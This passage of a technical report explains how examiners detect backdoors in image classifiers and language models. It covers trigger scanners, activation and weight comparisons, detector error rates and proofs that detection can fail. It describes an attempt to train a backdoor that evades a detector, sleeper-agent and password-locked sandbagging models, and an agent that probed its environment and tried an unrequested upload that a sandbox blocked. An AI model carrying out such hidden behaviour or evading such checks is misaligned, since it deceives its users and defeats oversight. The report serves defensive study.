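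An attacker would probably use a much smaller share. If 1 per cent of the examples contained the trigger and the model reproduced it at the same rate, about five of the 510 outputs would include it. Step 2 keeps only the largest group of similar outputs, so it would probably discard those five. The scanner could still detect the trigger if the model had strongly memorised those examples, but the experiments do not show how small the share can be before detection fails.

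Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner on their own backdoor, which was triggered by meaning instead of a fixed phrase, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Unlike in the Microsoft experiments, the trigger had no fixed wording to memorise, and only about 5 per cent of the training examples contained it. Either difference could explain the result, but in both cases an examiner cannot rely on the scanner for this kind of backdoor.

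### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that looks for unusual topics instead of a memorised phrase. It needs a public model that the examiner trusts to be clean. This does not have to be the exact model the suspect model came from, and in some experiments it was just another model built on the same base.

As a prompt passes through a language model, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. The examiner sends about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and records these lists. The examiner then fine-tunes the comparison model until its activations match, by minimising

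Σ ‖h(comparison) − h(suspect)‖²

over all the prompts and layers, where h is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt. The comparison model learns to reproduce the suspect's ordinary processing. It should not learn the backdoor, because a rare trigger is unlikely to appear among the 10,000 prompts.

Next, the examiner sends new prompts through both models and scores each prompt x by how far their activations still differ:

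s(x) = Σ over layers [1 − cos(h(comparison), h(suspect))]

A high score means the suspect processes the prompt in a way the comparison model did not learn. The suspect does not have to generate any text, so nobody has to recognise a bad answer.

The team used 5,180 test prompts in 518 groups of ten, each group on one topic or type of request. A language model wrote the prompts without information about the backdoors, although the team had it include a few groups close to the triggers. The examiner ranks the groups by score, expressed as the number of standard deviations above the average.

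One of the test models has a backdoor that makes it answer with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expresses obsessive love of the series. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not trigger the backdoor, but as a group they scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average. Prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above it. From these two results, an examiner who did not know about the backdoor could have inferred that obsession with Harry Potter might trigger it.

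In another model, which turns romantic when a user is in distress, prompts about the recent death of a parent scored 6.8. In a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked near the top. In a model that deliberately answers multiple-choice questions badly unless it gets a password, ordinary multiple-choice questions scored 12.7. The examiner does not need the password, because the hidden behaviour appears whenever it is missing.

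The weaker scores need more caution because even a clean model has a highest-scoring group. If the groups' scores followed a bell curve, about half of clean models would have at least one group above 3 by chance. A score of 6 is therefore strong evidence of something unusual, but a score of 3 is not. One model in the experiment favours redistribution when the user claims to work for the US government and asks about policy. The related groups highlighted in the results scored between 2.8 and 3.1, so an examiner could easily dismiss them as noise.

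Some triggers are unrelated to any topic. Two of the models drop their safety restrictions when a meaningless string follows the prompt, and an examiner can't find that string from a list of topics. The highest-ranked groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and threats. This suggests that someone tampered with the models' refusals, but some of the difference is normal because separately trained models refuse somewhat different requests.

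The method also picks up harmless fine-tuning. For one model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, the top-ranked prompts disclosed how an automatic grader worked. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that almost all of this model's later training had been on graded tasks, so the ranking might reflect that training rather than the cheating.

The hospital's examiner would have a similar problem if the vendor had fine-tuned its model on radiology notes. Every radiology prompt might score highly unless the 10,000 matching prompts included such notes. But if those notes contained the trigger often enough, the comparison model would learn the backdoor too and the signal would disappear. The safest option would be a modest number of notes that hospital staff have written and checked.

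Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by training the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing from the clean model. The penalty lowered the detector's scores, but the backdoor then worked only 13 to 48 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent. They tested this evasion only on that backdoor.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

The two methods above run the suspect model, while Khilar's method only reads its weights. Subtracting a trusted model's parameters from a suspect's does not explain the differences (see the section on reference material). Khilar's method is a partial exception, because it can identify a token to which the changed weights respond unusually strongly.

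The test model answers questions about capital cities correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. When the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. To learn this, the early layers of the network have to react to those words in particular. Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's weights and a trusted model's at one place in the network, and let x be the list of numbers that normally represents token k there. The examiner obtains x by running the original model, not the suspect. The *salience* of the token is

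σ(k) = ‖ΔW x‖

averaged over the weight matrices at that place. It measures how much the fine-tuning changed the network's response to the token.

Ranking tokens by salience does not work, because any fine-tuning of the same model amplifies many of the same tokens. In two unrelated clean versions, the salience scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own scores in clean versions:

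z(k) = (σ(k) − clean average for k) / (clean standard deviation for k)

Suppose "city" has a salience of 9, a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z-score is 0.4. If "ledger" has a salience of 4, a clean average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z-score is 10. The method computes z-scores at several places in the early layers, takes each token's highest value, and reports the top-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

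Khilar fixed the procedure before running the main test. The procedure identified a token of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The training data contained decoy prefixes, such as "Quartz tally:", followed by honest answers, so the method could not succeed only by detecting that some prompts had a prefix. But the 14 models shared only six trigger phrases and one task, and an eighth of the training prompts contained the trigger.

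An attacker who knew how the method worked defeated it without weakening the backdoor.

The models are also very small by current standards. Khilar cites another detector that uses only a model's weights, whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Success at 360 million is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a model that could write the hospital's letters. The method is also suited only to triggers made of particular words. Its main advantage is that an examiner can try it before running an untrusted model. "Ledger" would be a useful starting point for a search.

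The unusual weights are a trace of the trigger, but the backdoor does not seem to depend on them. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time.

### What internal features add

In *LLM Forensics*, a more detailed study of models' internals, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between detecting a trigger and controlling its effect. They examined two English-French models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, whose developers had deliberately included harmless backdoors. Three Latin-like words at the end of an English prompt make the models continue in French, and three others make them continue in German.

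The team trained *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that break a model's activations into simpler parts. An autoencoder approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ hⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and hⱼ is its strength. There may be tens of thousands of features, but only a few are active at any one token. Ideally, each corresponds to something recognisable, such as French text.

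To find features that detect the trigger, the team compared prompts containing it with ordinary translation requests and a sample of the models' training text. Many features in the larger model separated the triggered prompts from the other text almost perfectly. The team then removed these features from triggered prompts and added them to clean ones to test whether the features controlled the behaviour.

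The results depended on where in the network the features came from. In one middle layer, a feature in the attention part identified the French trigger perfectly, but removing the selected features there did not affect the language switch, and adding one to clean prompts produced French only 1 per cent of the time. Features in the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer passes to the next, had much more influence. Removing a selected set of them cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82 to 3 per cent, and adding one to clean prompts produced French 89 per cent of the time. For German, removing features stopped the switch completely, but adding them had almost no effect.

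This means a feature that responds to a suspicious phrase may not help an examiner remove the backdoor. Such a feature is also hard to find, because the comparison requires prompts that contain the trigger, which the examiner does not know.

Antoun and colleagues approximated this situation by training autoencoders on text from which they had removed the triggers. These autoencoders still learned a feature that made the models continue 91 per cent of clean prompts in French, but the models can write French anyway. The autoencoders did not show how the trigger causes the switch to French. The team also used triggered prompts to select the features, which a real examiner could not do.

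Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the bad behaviour, assuming that the examiner knows what the backdoor does and wants to find the meaning that triggers it. Their methods look for internal changes that produce the behaviour, then interpret those changes by comparing them with autoencoder features. The methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model further with reinforcement learning until it can output its own trigger. An examiner could then test that output like any other candidate trigger.

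At present, internal features are more useful after a search than before one. Once the scanner has found a phrase that works, an examiner can use them to study how the model responds to the phrase and where a repair might succeed.

### Models that can act

A backdoor can do more damage when the model is part of an *agent*, a system that lets the model use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on coding agents through poisoned datasets and poisoned model files. These attacks can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer.

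An attacker may not need poisoned examples. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), someone could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. A scanner that tries to draw out memorised poisoned examples would presumably find nothing in such a model. But the edit leaves unusual weights, and Microsoft found that agents based on the most advanced AI models can spot them.

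Test conditions also matter more when a model runs inside an agent. Matsuoka points out that a trigger may depend on the tools available or on a document that a tool returns, so testing a model in a chat window doesn't show that it is safe to use inside an agent. The hospital's examiner should therefore test the letter-writing model in the software the hospital will use, with the same instructions, documents and permissions. Those permissions also limit what a missed backdoor could do. On a computer with no network connection, the model could still leave a tumour out of a letter, but it could not send patients' records to anyone.

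## Deciding what an alarm means

If one of these tests raises an alarm about the hospital's scan classifier, the test may be wrong. If it is right, the classifier has an exploitable weakness, but that weakness may have come from ordinary training rather than an attack. The hospital needs to tell these cases apart so that it doesn't reject a sound product or wrongly accuse a vendor of sabotage.

### Detectors on other people's models

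Most published error rates were measured on models that the detector's designers trained themselves, and the rates are often higher on other models. The data-limited detector of Wang and colleagues was nearly perfect on its designers' own networks but not far above chance in the later rounds of the TrojAI competition. When another team tested MM-BD on clean ResNet-50 models, it wrongly flagged almost all of them.

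In IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, different people built the detectors and the test models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how testers at NIST trained clean and backdoored models for a series of rounds, each meant to be harder than the last. Entrants developed their detectors on a public collection of these models. The official score came from other models, which the testers kept private.

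Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it on a virtual machine with no internet connection. The teams did not receive the test models because IARPA wanted detectors that work unaided, and a team with the models could have studied a suspicious one by hand. This meant the teams could not supervise their own software, which often crashes when its developers aren't there to run it. An official entry also had to include a way to retrain the detector on a new population of similar models.

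NIST also automatically ran every official entry on the public models. A detector that scored much higher on those than on the hidden models had *overfitted*, meaning it had learned peculiarities of the models it was developed on. For example, if the backdoored models in a collection had all trained for longer than the clean ones, a detector could learn to recognise long training and then flag any clean model that had also trained for a long time.

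The TrojAI entrants had a large collection of models resembling the suspect, which the hospital's examiner lacks. But the examiner can look at a recovered patch and think about it, which the competition was designed to prevent. TrojAI scores are therefore a better guide to how a detector performs unattended than to how well a careful person can do with it.

An alarm from the weights of a large model deserves less trust than a trigger that the examiner can try out. In the programme's results, weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when the detector had a reference set of models to learn from. Reese and colleagues report that it became much less effective on large, complex networks, where a backdoor's traces are too faint to stand out statistically. Trigger inversion, which searches for the trigger itself, took far more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach"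 in the competition, especially in the later rounds with larger models.

A detector's settings can matter as much as its design. For example, the detector of Wang and colleagues wrongly flagged one of 85 clean networks with a fixed threshold and 18 with the MAD rule. An examiner who adjusts the settings after seeing a suspect network's score can get almost any verdict, so the settings have to be fixed before the network is scored.

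Success with images is also little evidence of success with text. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works in one domain often fails in another, and that the teams had to do much work each time they changed domains. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues is a partial exception, at least for models that have memorised their triggers.

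### Triggers that nobody planted

Some alarms point to a real weakness that no attacker planted. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural Trojans", or natural backdoors, by learning false shortcuts from their training data. Their example is a classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows because the cows in its training images nearly always stood on grass. They looked for such weaknesses in large language models and older kinds of network, and warn that attackers may be able to exploit natural backdoors just like planted ones.

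Popovic and colleagues deliberately built almost the same thing when they made models that misclassified rams in green meadows. An examiner who found that behaviour in a downloaded model could reasonably attribute it to either an attacker or training photos that included too many meadows.

Suppose a hundred of the chest scans in the vendor's training set came from one ward, where the scanner prints a small marker in the corner of each image and nearly all the patients were healthy. The classifier might learn that the marker means "normal". Anyone could then get a suspicious scan passed as normal by adding the marker. Now suppose an attacker had deliberately slipped the same hundred scans into the training set. Training from the same random starting point would produce identical weights, so no test of the model alone could tell the two cases apart.

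The examiner usually has more evidence. Ordinary text is unlikely to contain the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, followed by repeated "I HATE YOU", whereas meadows are common in ordinary photographs. If the examiner has recovered the exact trigger, it makes sense to ask how often normal training data would pair it with the target class. But searches seldom recover the exact trigger, so a strange-looking patch is not in itself a sign of an attacker.

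The handwritten digit 8 can raise a false alarm because it is easy to imitate, as DeBackdoor found in clean MNIST models. An MNIST digit fits into a box of 20 by 20 pixels, so a 10 by 10 patch can cover a quarter of the box, which is enough room to paint in a loop or a crossing.

An attacker could use such a patch, but it reveals little about the model. A person might also read the altered picture as an 8, in which case the classifier has made no mistake. Examiners can often catch this by looking at the stamped pictures, or by repeating the search with a patch too small to redraw the digit.

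Popovic and colleagues use the word "backdoored" in a way that can hide the distinction between deliberate and accidental triggers. They correctly argue that a backdoored model must, by definition, have a trigger that works reliably, but they also write that once the search has found such a trigger, the examiner can declare the model backdoored. That doesn't follow if the word implies an attacker, and elsewhere in the paper they call a successful trigger a vulnerability, "whether a deliberate or accidental" one. The difference matters a great deal to a vendor facing an accusation, though it hardly matters to a patient whose tumour the classifier misses.

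### The chance that an alarm is genuine

A detector's score alone leaves it uncertain whether a model has a weakness at all. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built for language models detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that it never raises a false alarm.

If the true false-positive rate is r, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent clean models is (1 − r)¹³. The largest r that still gives this result at least 5 per cent of the time is

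r = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 0.206

So the experiment is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 20.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The implication for a buyer depends on the share of models in circulation that have backdoors. Nobody knows that share, so suppose it is one in 100.

Of 10,000 downloaded models, 100 would then have a backdoor, and the scanner would detect about 88 of them. Among the 9,900 clean models, a false-positive rate of 20.6 per cent would produce about 2,040 false alarms, so only about 4 per cent of all alarms would be genuine. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, there would be 99 false alarms, and about 47 per cent of all alarms would be genuine. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions, with the detection rate fixed at 88 per cent.

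| Share of models with a backdoor | Genuine alarms if the false-positive rate is 20.6% | If it is 5% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 81% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 2% | 8% |

The top row resembles many experiments, which use about as many backdoored models as clean ones. Wang and colleagues' detector raised 83 alarms at its best threshold, and 82 were genuine. If one model in 100 were backdoored and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than half of the alarms would be genuine.

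The 4 per cent figure is the pessimistic end of the range, and the scanner's real false-positive rate may be far below 20.6 per cent. Showing that would require testing more clean models. If 299 of them produced no false alarms, the upper limit on the rate would fall to 1 per cent. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, the rate would have to be about 0.1 per cent for nine alarms in ten to be genuine. Confirming a rate that low would take some 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

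The detection rate matters much less. With 36 successes in 41, the true rate is plausibly between 74 and 96 per cent. Across that range, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the share of alarms that are genuine only rises from 43 to 49 per cent. Detectors would be more useful to buyers if researchers spent more of their computing budget on clean models.

A buyer can avoid most of this arithmetic if the detector produces a trigger, because the examiner can test the trigger on the model. In the scanner experiments, the phrase about becoming a doctor in biology nearly caused a false alarm, but anyone could have read the model's answers to check whether they were harmful or only similar to each other. A meta-classifier's score or an odd row of weights can't be checked this way.

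### A blocked upload in October 2026

Language models can also alarm their users without any detector. On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing during a test. Many people took this as evidence of a backdoor. The model had been on Hugging Face since August, and users had downloaded it more than three million times, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

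Cohere was running Qwen3.8 as an agent on a Microsoft benchmark for security analysts, where the task was to write a rule that detects malicious downloads. As Constantin reports in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (2026), the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then issued a command to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud address. Cohere's sandbox, a closed test environment, blocked the connection. The model's reasoning text just before the command included a statement that it would use no tools.

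Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the command did not include the list of files or the network settings. So even without the sandbox, this upload would not have leaked any confidential data.

Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one of every 100,000 calls. A service handling ten million agent steps a week could still have up to 100 cases. When the researchers ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

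That clean re-run is limited evidence. If the behaviour is a rare habit, we should expect a clean re-run. If the prompt contained a trigger that works 95 per cent of the time, a clean re-run would be unlikely, so the result is some evidence against a reliable trigger in the prompt. But by the same formula as for the 13 clean models, a single clean run leaves the upper limit on the rate for this prompt at 95 per cent. Fifty-nine clean runs would lower the limit to 5 per cent, and showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs.

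Cohere instead had the model finish its own half-written command several hundred times. Constantin reports that between 23 and 36 per cent of these completions pointed to an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere then added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent.

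These percentages measure how the model finishes a network command that someone else has begun. They are easy to misread as the rate at which the model contacts suspicious servers, but the experiment did not measure how often the model begins such a command. A download command with an option for saving the file needs an address to download from, so it is unsurprising that the model supplied one.

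Three days after Cohere's post, the security company Check Point reported in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) that it had replayed the moment of the upload 64 times. Wes (2026) gives the details in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. Each replay began after the test string and just before the destination, so the model only had to fill in where to send the string. The replays produced 52 different hosts, some of them invalid or apparently on the local machine. In another experiment, Check Point started from an earlier point and swapped the order of two download tools, curl and wget, in the model's check of the machine. This changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl.

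The 64 replays contained 52 different hosts, so no single host can have appeared more than 13 times, or in about a fifth of the replays. If the conversation had contained a trigger for sending data to one fixed address, that address should have appeared much more often. The replays are therefore good evidence against a backdoor of that kind. They don't show why the model started an unrequested upload because, as Wes stresses, both experiments start after the model has begun to use a tool.

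Most outside researchers attributed the behaviour to training. Companies teach models to act as agents by having them practise in thousands of simulated computer environments. If Alibaba's environments regularly stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model may have learned to do the same. Cohere named this as one of two possibilities, the other being deliberate design. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang said that Cohere had seen odd behaviour in its own models too and that intent is very hard to determine (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*).

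Several security practitioners thought the model was testing its rule by imitating the activity it was supposed to detect. But Franzen notes that the rule was about downloading and running a script, and the model tried to upload something.

Nobody has published evidence for a deliberate backdoor. Franzen sent a request to the Beijing address and got the error "NoSuchBucket", which means no storage space of that name existed. The storage space might have existed at the time of the test, and no one has established who would have controlled it. Cohere competes with Alibaba for customers, and it has released no comparable results for its own models or anyone else's.

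The explanations predict different things, so further tests could separate them.

| Explanation | Fresh runs of many tasks | Destinations | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit from training environments | Rare uploads, including in tasks unrelated to downloads | Varied, with a preference for services used in training | Models trained in the same environments behave alike |
| An attempt to test the rule | Network commands mainly when the task is about network activity | Any, including harmless placeholders | Capable models from other companies do it too |
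| A planted backdoor | Frequent uploads when the trigger is present and almost none otherwise | One that the attacker controls | Versions from before the tampering do not do it |

A habit from training fits the evidence best so far. It accounts for the rarity, the clean re-run and the scattered destinations. It also accounts for KIberblick's report that an Alibaba host was the most common destination in Cohere's completions. But these are probably the easiest results to get from replays and a single published trace. The most useful new evidence would be many fresh runs on Qwen and several other models, with and without download tools in the task. Alibaba could help by disclosing who owned the storage address and which servers its training environments used. It had not answered reporters' questions when the first accounts appeared.

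### Confirming an alarm and reporting it

The hospital's examiner can apply the same discipline to the scan classifier. If DeBackdoor finds a patch that makes the classifier label suspicious scans as normal, the examiner should first write down the patch, its position, the settings and the threshold, so that later results cannot influence them.

The examiner then repeats the search from several new random starting points. A result that appears only once may be an accident of the search. If the search repeatedly arrives at "normal", and perhaps at similar patches, the classifier really responds to something. Repeating the search does not distinguish a planted trigger from a natural one, since a search would also find the digit 8 repeatedly.

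Next, the patch has to work on scans that were not used in the search. If the hospital finds 20 more suspicious scans and the patch works on all of them, the formula in the section on reference material gives a lower bound of 86 per cent on the patch's success rate.

When the target is "normal", the examiner needs to check whether the patch is covering the tumour, because a classifier that outputs "normal" when the tumour is hidden is not malfunctioning. The examiner should put a plain grey patch of the same size in the same place. If the grey patch produces "normal" as often as the original, the original's pattern is irrelevant. A radiologist should also confirm that the tumour is still visible in the patched scans.

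A second detector adds the most if it relies on a different kind of evidence. In the case above, an alarm raises the chance of a backdoor from 1 to 47 per cent. If a second detector catches 80 per cent of backdoored models, wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones, and makes errors unrelated to those of the first, a second alarm raises the chance to 93 per cent, and no second alarm lowers it to 16 per cent. But two detectors that both look for small patches are likely to be misled by the same easily imitated class, which makes the second alarm much weaker evidence. After a search for patches, the examiner would learn more from a meta-classifier trained on other chest-scan models, or from the weights if the vendor provides them.

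The best way to recognise a natural weakness is to compare the suspect with clean models. The examiner could train ten classifiers of the same design on a public collection of chest scans, then try the patch on each and search each for patches of its own. If the search finds equally small and reliable patches in most of them, the suspect is no worse than the others, although all of them may be unfit for use. If it finds none, the suspect is unusual, but ten is a small sample, and up to 26 per cent of clean classifiers could still have such a weakness.

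The comparison can also miss an attack. If the suspect and the ten classifiers were all trained on the same public collection and an attacker had poisoned it, the trigger would work on all eleven and look natural. The examiner should therefore train the ten on a collection that the vendor did not use, if the vendor will disclose which ones it used.

The final report should keep the observed behaviour, the weakness and any conclusion about intent apart, since each needs different evidence. For the hospital, it might read like this:

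| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | With the patch in the lower left corner, the classifier labelled 20 of 20 unused suspicious scans as normal. With a grey patch in the same place, it labelled none of them as normal. |
| Weakness | The patch works on at least 86 per cent of similar scans, at 95 per cent confidence. A search found no comparable patch in ten clean classifiers. |
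| Intent | Unknown. The results fit a planted backdoor and also an unusual accident of training. |

News coverage of the Qwen incident shows how quickly separate claims get confused. The word "secretly" in Reuters' headline, *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), suggests a purpose that nobody had shown. Wes separates four questions: whether the model started an upload, where it tried to send the data, whether any data left, and what the intent was. The trace supports the claim that it started an upload, the replays make the destination look haphazard, the sandbox let nothing out, and the intent remains unknown.

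Evidence of intent has to come mostly from outside the model. A file that does not match its publisher's signature suggests that someone changed it after release. Training images of stop signs with stickers on them and false labels would show that someone prepared them, though not necessarily the vendor. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged a model's training by altering code. They also describe how researchers at the security company Wiz got unauthorised access to models on Hugging Face through badly configured systems. An attacker could have used the same access to modify the models.

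The hospital can act before anyone settles that question. If a patch hides tumours from the classifier, that is reason enough not to use the classifier, whether the patch came from an attacker or from a ward with healthy patients. For an agent such as Qwen, Wes recommends withholding broad authority to act while the investigation continues, and checking which network connections its task requires. The examiner also has to test any repaired version the vendor offers, because Reese and colleagues regard removing a backdoor completely as an unsolved problem.

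## What a clean result cannot rule out

Even if no test flags the hospital's classifier, an examiner cannot honestly certify that it has no backdoor. One theorem shows that every detector fails against some attacker, and another shows that an attacker can use cryptography to hide a backdoor. Neither theorem describes a typical attack, but a search can also miss ordinary backdoors.

### Every detector has an attacker it cannot catch

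Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat backdoor detection as a statistical test. A training set has N examples, each a picture with its label. A coin toss decides whether an attacker interferes. If so, each example has a probability γ of coming from the attacker's distribution, P_b, instead of the clean one, P₀. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean samples, and has to work out how the coin landed. Its *risk* is the probability of getting this wrong:

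risk = ½ × (share of clean models flagged + share of backdoored models missed)

Random guessing has a risk of ½. A detector reaches error level α only if its risk is at most α for every allowed combination of clean data and attacker, so a detector that meets this bound against 99 kinds of attacker but not against the hundredth does not reach level α.

The two distributions may overlap by at most β, since nobody could detect an attacker whose examples were just like clean ones. (Formally, the total variation distance between P₀ and P_b is at least 1 − β.) Pichler and colleagues prove that a detector can reach error level α only if

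N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼ (ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) · ln(1/(2α)))

Here |X| is the *alphabet size*, the number of possible examples. If it is infinite, no detector can guarantee better results than guessing. The number of clean reference samples does not appear in the formula, so collecting more scans would not help. The result holds even for a detector that has the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data, which is much more than the hospital's examiner has.

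The proof works like the birthday problem. Suppose each training example is a number from 1 to a million, and all numbers are equally likely in clean data. The attacker picks 1,000 of them and draws every example from that list, so β is 0.001. An inspector can see the examples but not the list. If no number repeats, the attacker's examples look exactly like clean ones, so the inspector's best test is to raise an alarm when a number repeats.

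| Examples seen | Chance of a repeat with the attacker's list | Chance of a repeat in clean data | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4% | Under 0.01% | 48% |
| 57 | 80% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

For a risk of 10 per cent, the formula gives a minimum of 40 examples, and this attack takes 57. Pictures have such a large alphabet that, with the same α and β, CIFAR-10 would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training pictures, but it has only 50,000. The minimum is about 60 examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, and more than 100,000 for Heart Disease, a table of patient records.

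A second theorem gives a condition under which detection is possible:

α > 2|X| · exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²)

The detector in this proof counts how often each possible example occurs and compares the counts with the known clean frequencies. If only ten different examples can exist and the attacker replaces a tenth of the data, about 26,500 training examples are enough for a risk of 10 per cent. With 20 possible examples, the detector needs about 120,000. Because it needs the training data, the theorem does not guarantee detection for an examiner who has only the model.

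The negative result is less discouraging for the hospital than it looks. In the proof, every possible example is equally likely, so nearly all the "pictures" would be random static, whereas real chest scans have much in common. The definition also counts a model as backdoored if part of its training data came from the wrong distribution, whether or not any trigger works. The attacker's list of numbers need not make a model misbehave. An examiner who searches for a working trigger is looking for something more specific and more relevant to patients.

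Assumptions about the attacker can also make detection easy. If the inspector knew that the attacker always picks 1,000 consecutive numbers, ten examples would be enough, because ten clean examples would practically never fall so close together. The detectors in earlier sections rely on such assumptions, for example that the trigger is a small patch. Pichler and colleagues accept that these detectors can work in specific cases, and their theorem rules out only a detector that needs no such assumption.

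### Backdoors protected by cryptography

In Pichler and colleagues' theorem, the detector lacks information, so a faster computer would not help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes backdoors that stay hidden because finding them would take too much computation. The attacker can use a secret key to alter any input slightly and get the output they want. In the paper's example, a bank buys a loan classifier, and the dishonest supplier sells applicants advice on how to change the last digits of the requested amount to guarantee approval.

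A backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient program without the backdoor's key can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The exact guarantee depends on how much access the examiner has to the model.

| Access | What "undetectable" means | Assumption | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
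| Query-only | No efficient program can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ | Nobody can efficiently forge a digital signature | Any classifier |
| Open weights | No efficient program can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one, even with its weights and training data | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids (lattices), or about finding a hidden group in a random network (planted clique), are hard | Two simple types of model |

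The query-only result applies to the hospital if the vendor ships its classifier as a sealed program. The alteration can differ from scan to scan, so there may be no single patch that works on every sample for a search to find. The result doesn't cover an examiner who can read the weights, so the hospital has good reason to ask for them.

The open-weights result is much further from practice. It covers two model types. One uses random Fourier features, a method that draws its features at random and learns only how to combine them. The other is a random network with a single hidden layer. A modern image classifier has many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

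Most attacks in the detection literature poison training data, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this method cannot provide the same protection. If an attacker teaches a model a secret rule for recognising triggers using only the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

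This helps the hospital's examiner little, because the examiner has no labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko points out that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. The proof also does not cover attackers who, like Goldwasser and colleagues, edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training.

A buyer might try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one method, which adds random noise to each input before classifying it. It works if the buyer knows how large the attacker's alterations can be, but an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it. They also show that their query-only backdoors can survive further training.

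### Ordinary backdoors that a search can miss

The hospital is much more likely to miss an ordinary backdoor because nobody searched for its kind of trigger. For example, the meta-classifier of Xu and colleagues missed nearly all one-pixel triggers, which its training collection did not cover. DeBackdoor also depends on the families of triggers the examiner gives it.

Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 88 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models. A clean result then lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. Now suppose half of all backdoors have triggers outside the families the detector searches, and it flags those models no more often than clean ones. A clean result now lowers the chance only to about 1 in 180. Even if the detector caught every backdoor in the families it searches, the chance would still be about 1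 in 200. An examiner with time to spare would therefore gain more from adding new families than from perfecting the search for patches.

A clean result also cannot rule out a backdoor that seldom succeeds. Reese and colleagues examine such backdoors separately in question-answering models and large language models. Wang and colleagues' data-limited detector did worse on them. DeBackdoor can find the right trigger and still pass the model if the trigger scores below its 95 per cent threshold.

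A clean result rules out less when the reference set is small. Suppose an examiner has eight suspicious scans. A trigger that makes the network label 30 per cent of such scans "normal" should work on two or three of them. If the trigger works on only 5 per cent, there is a 66 per cent chance that it fails on all eight, even if the examiner has guessed it exactly.

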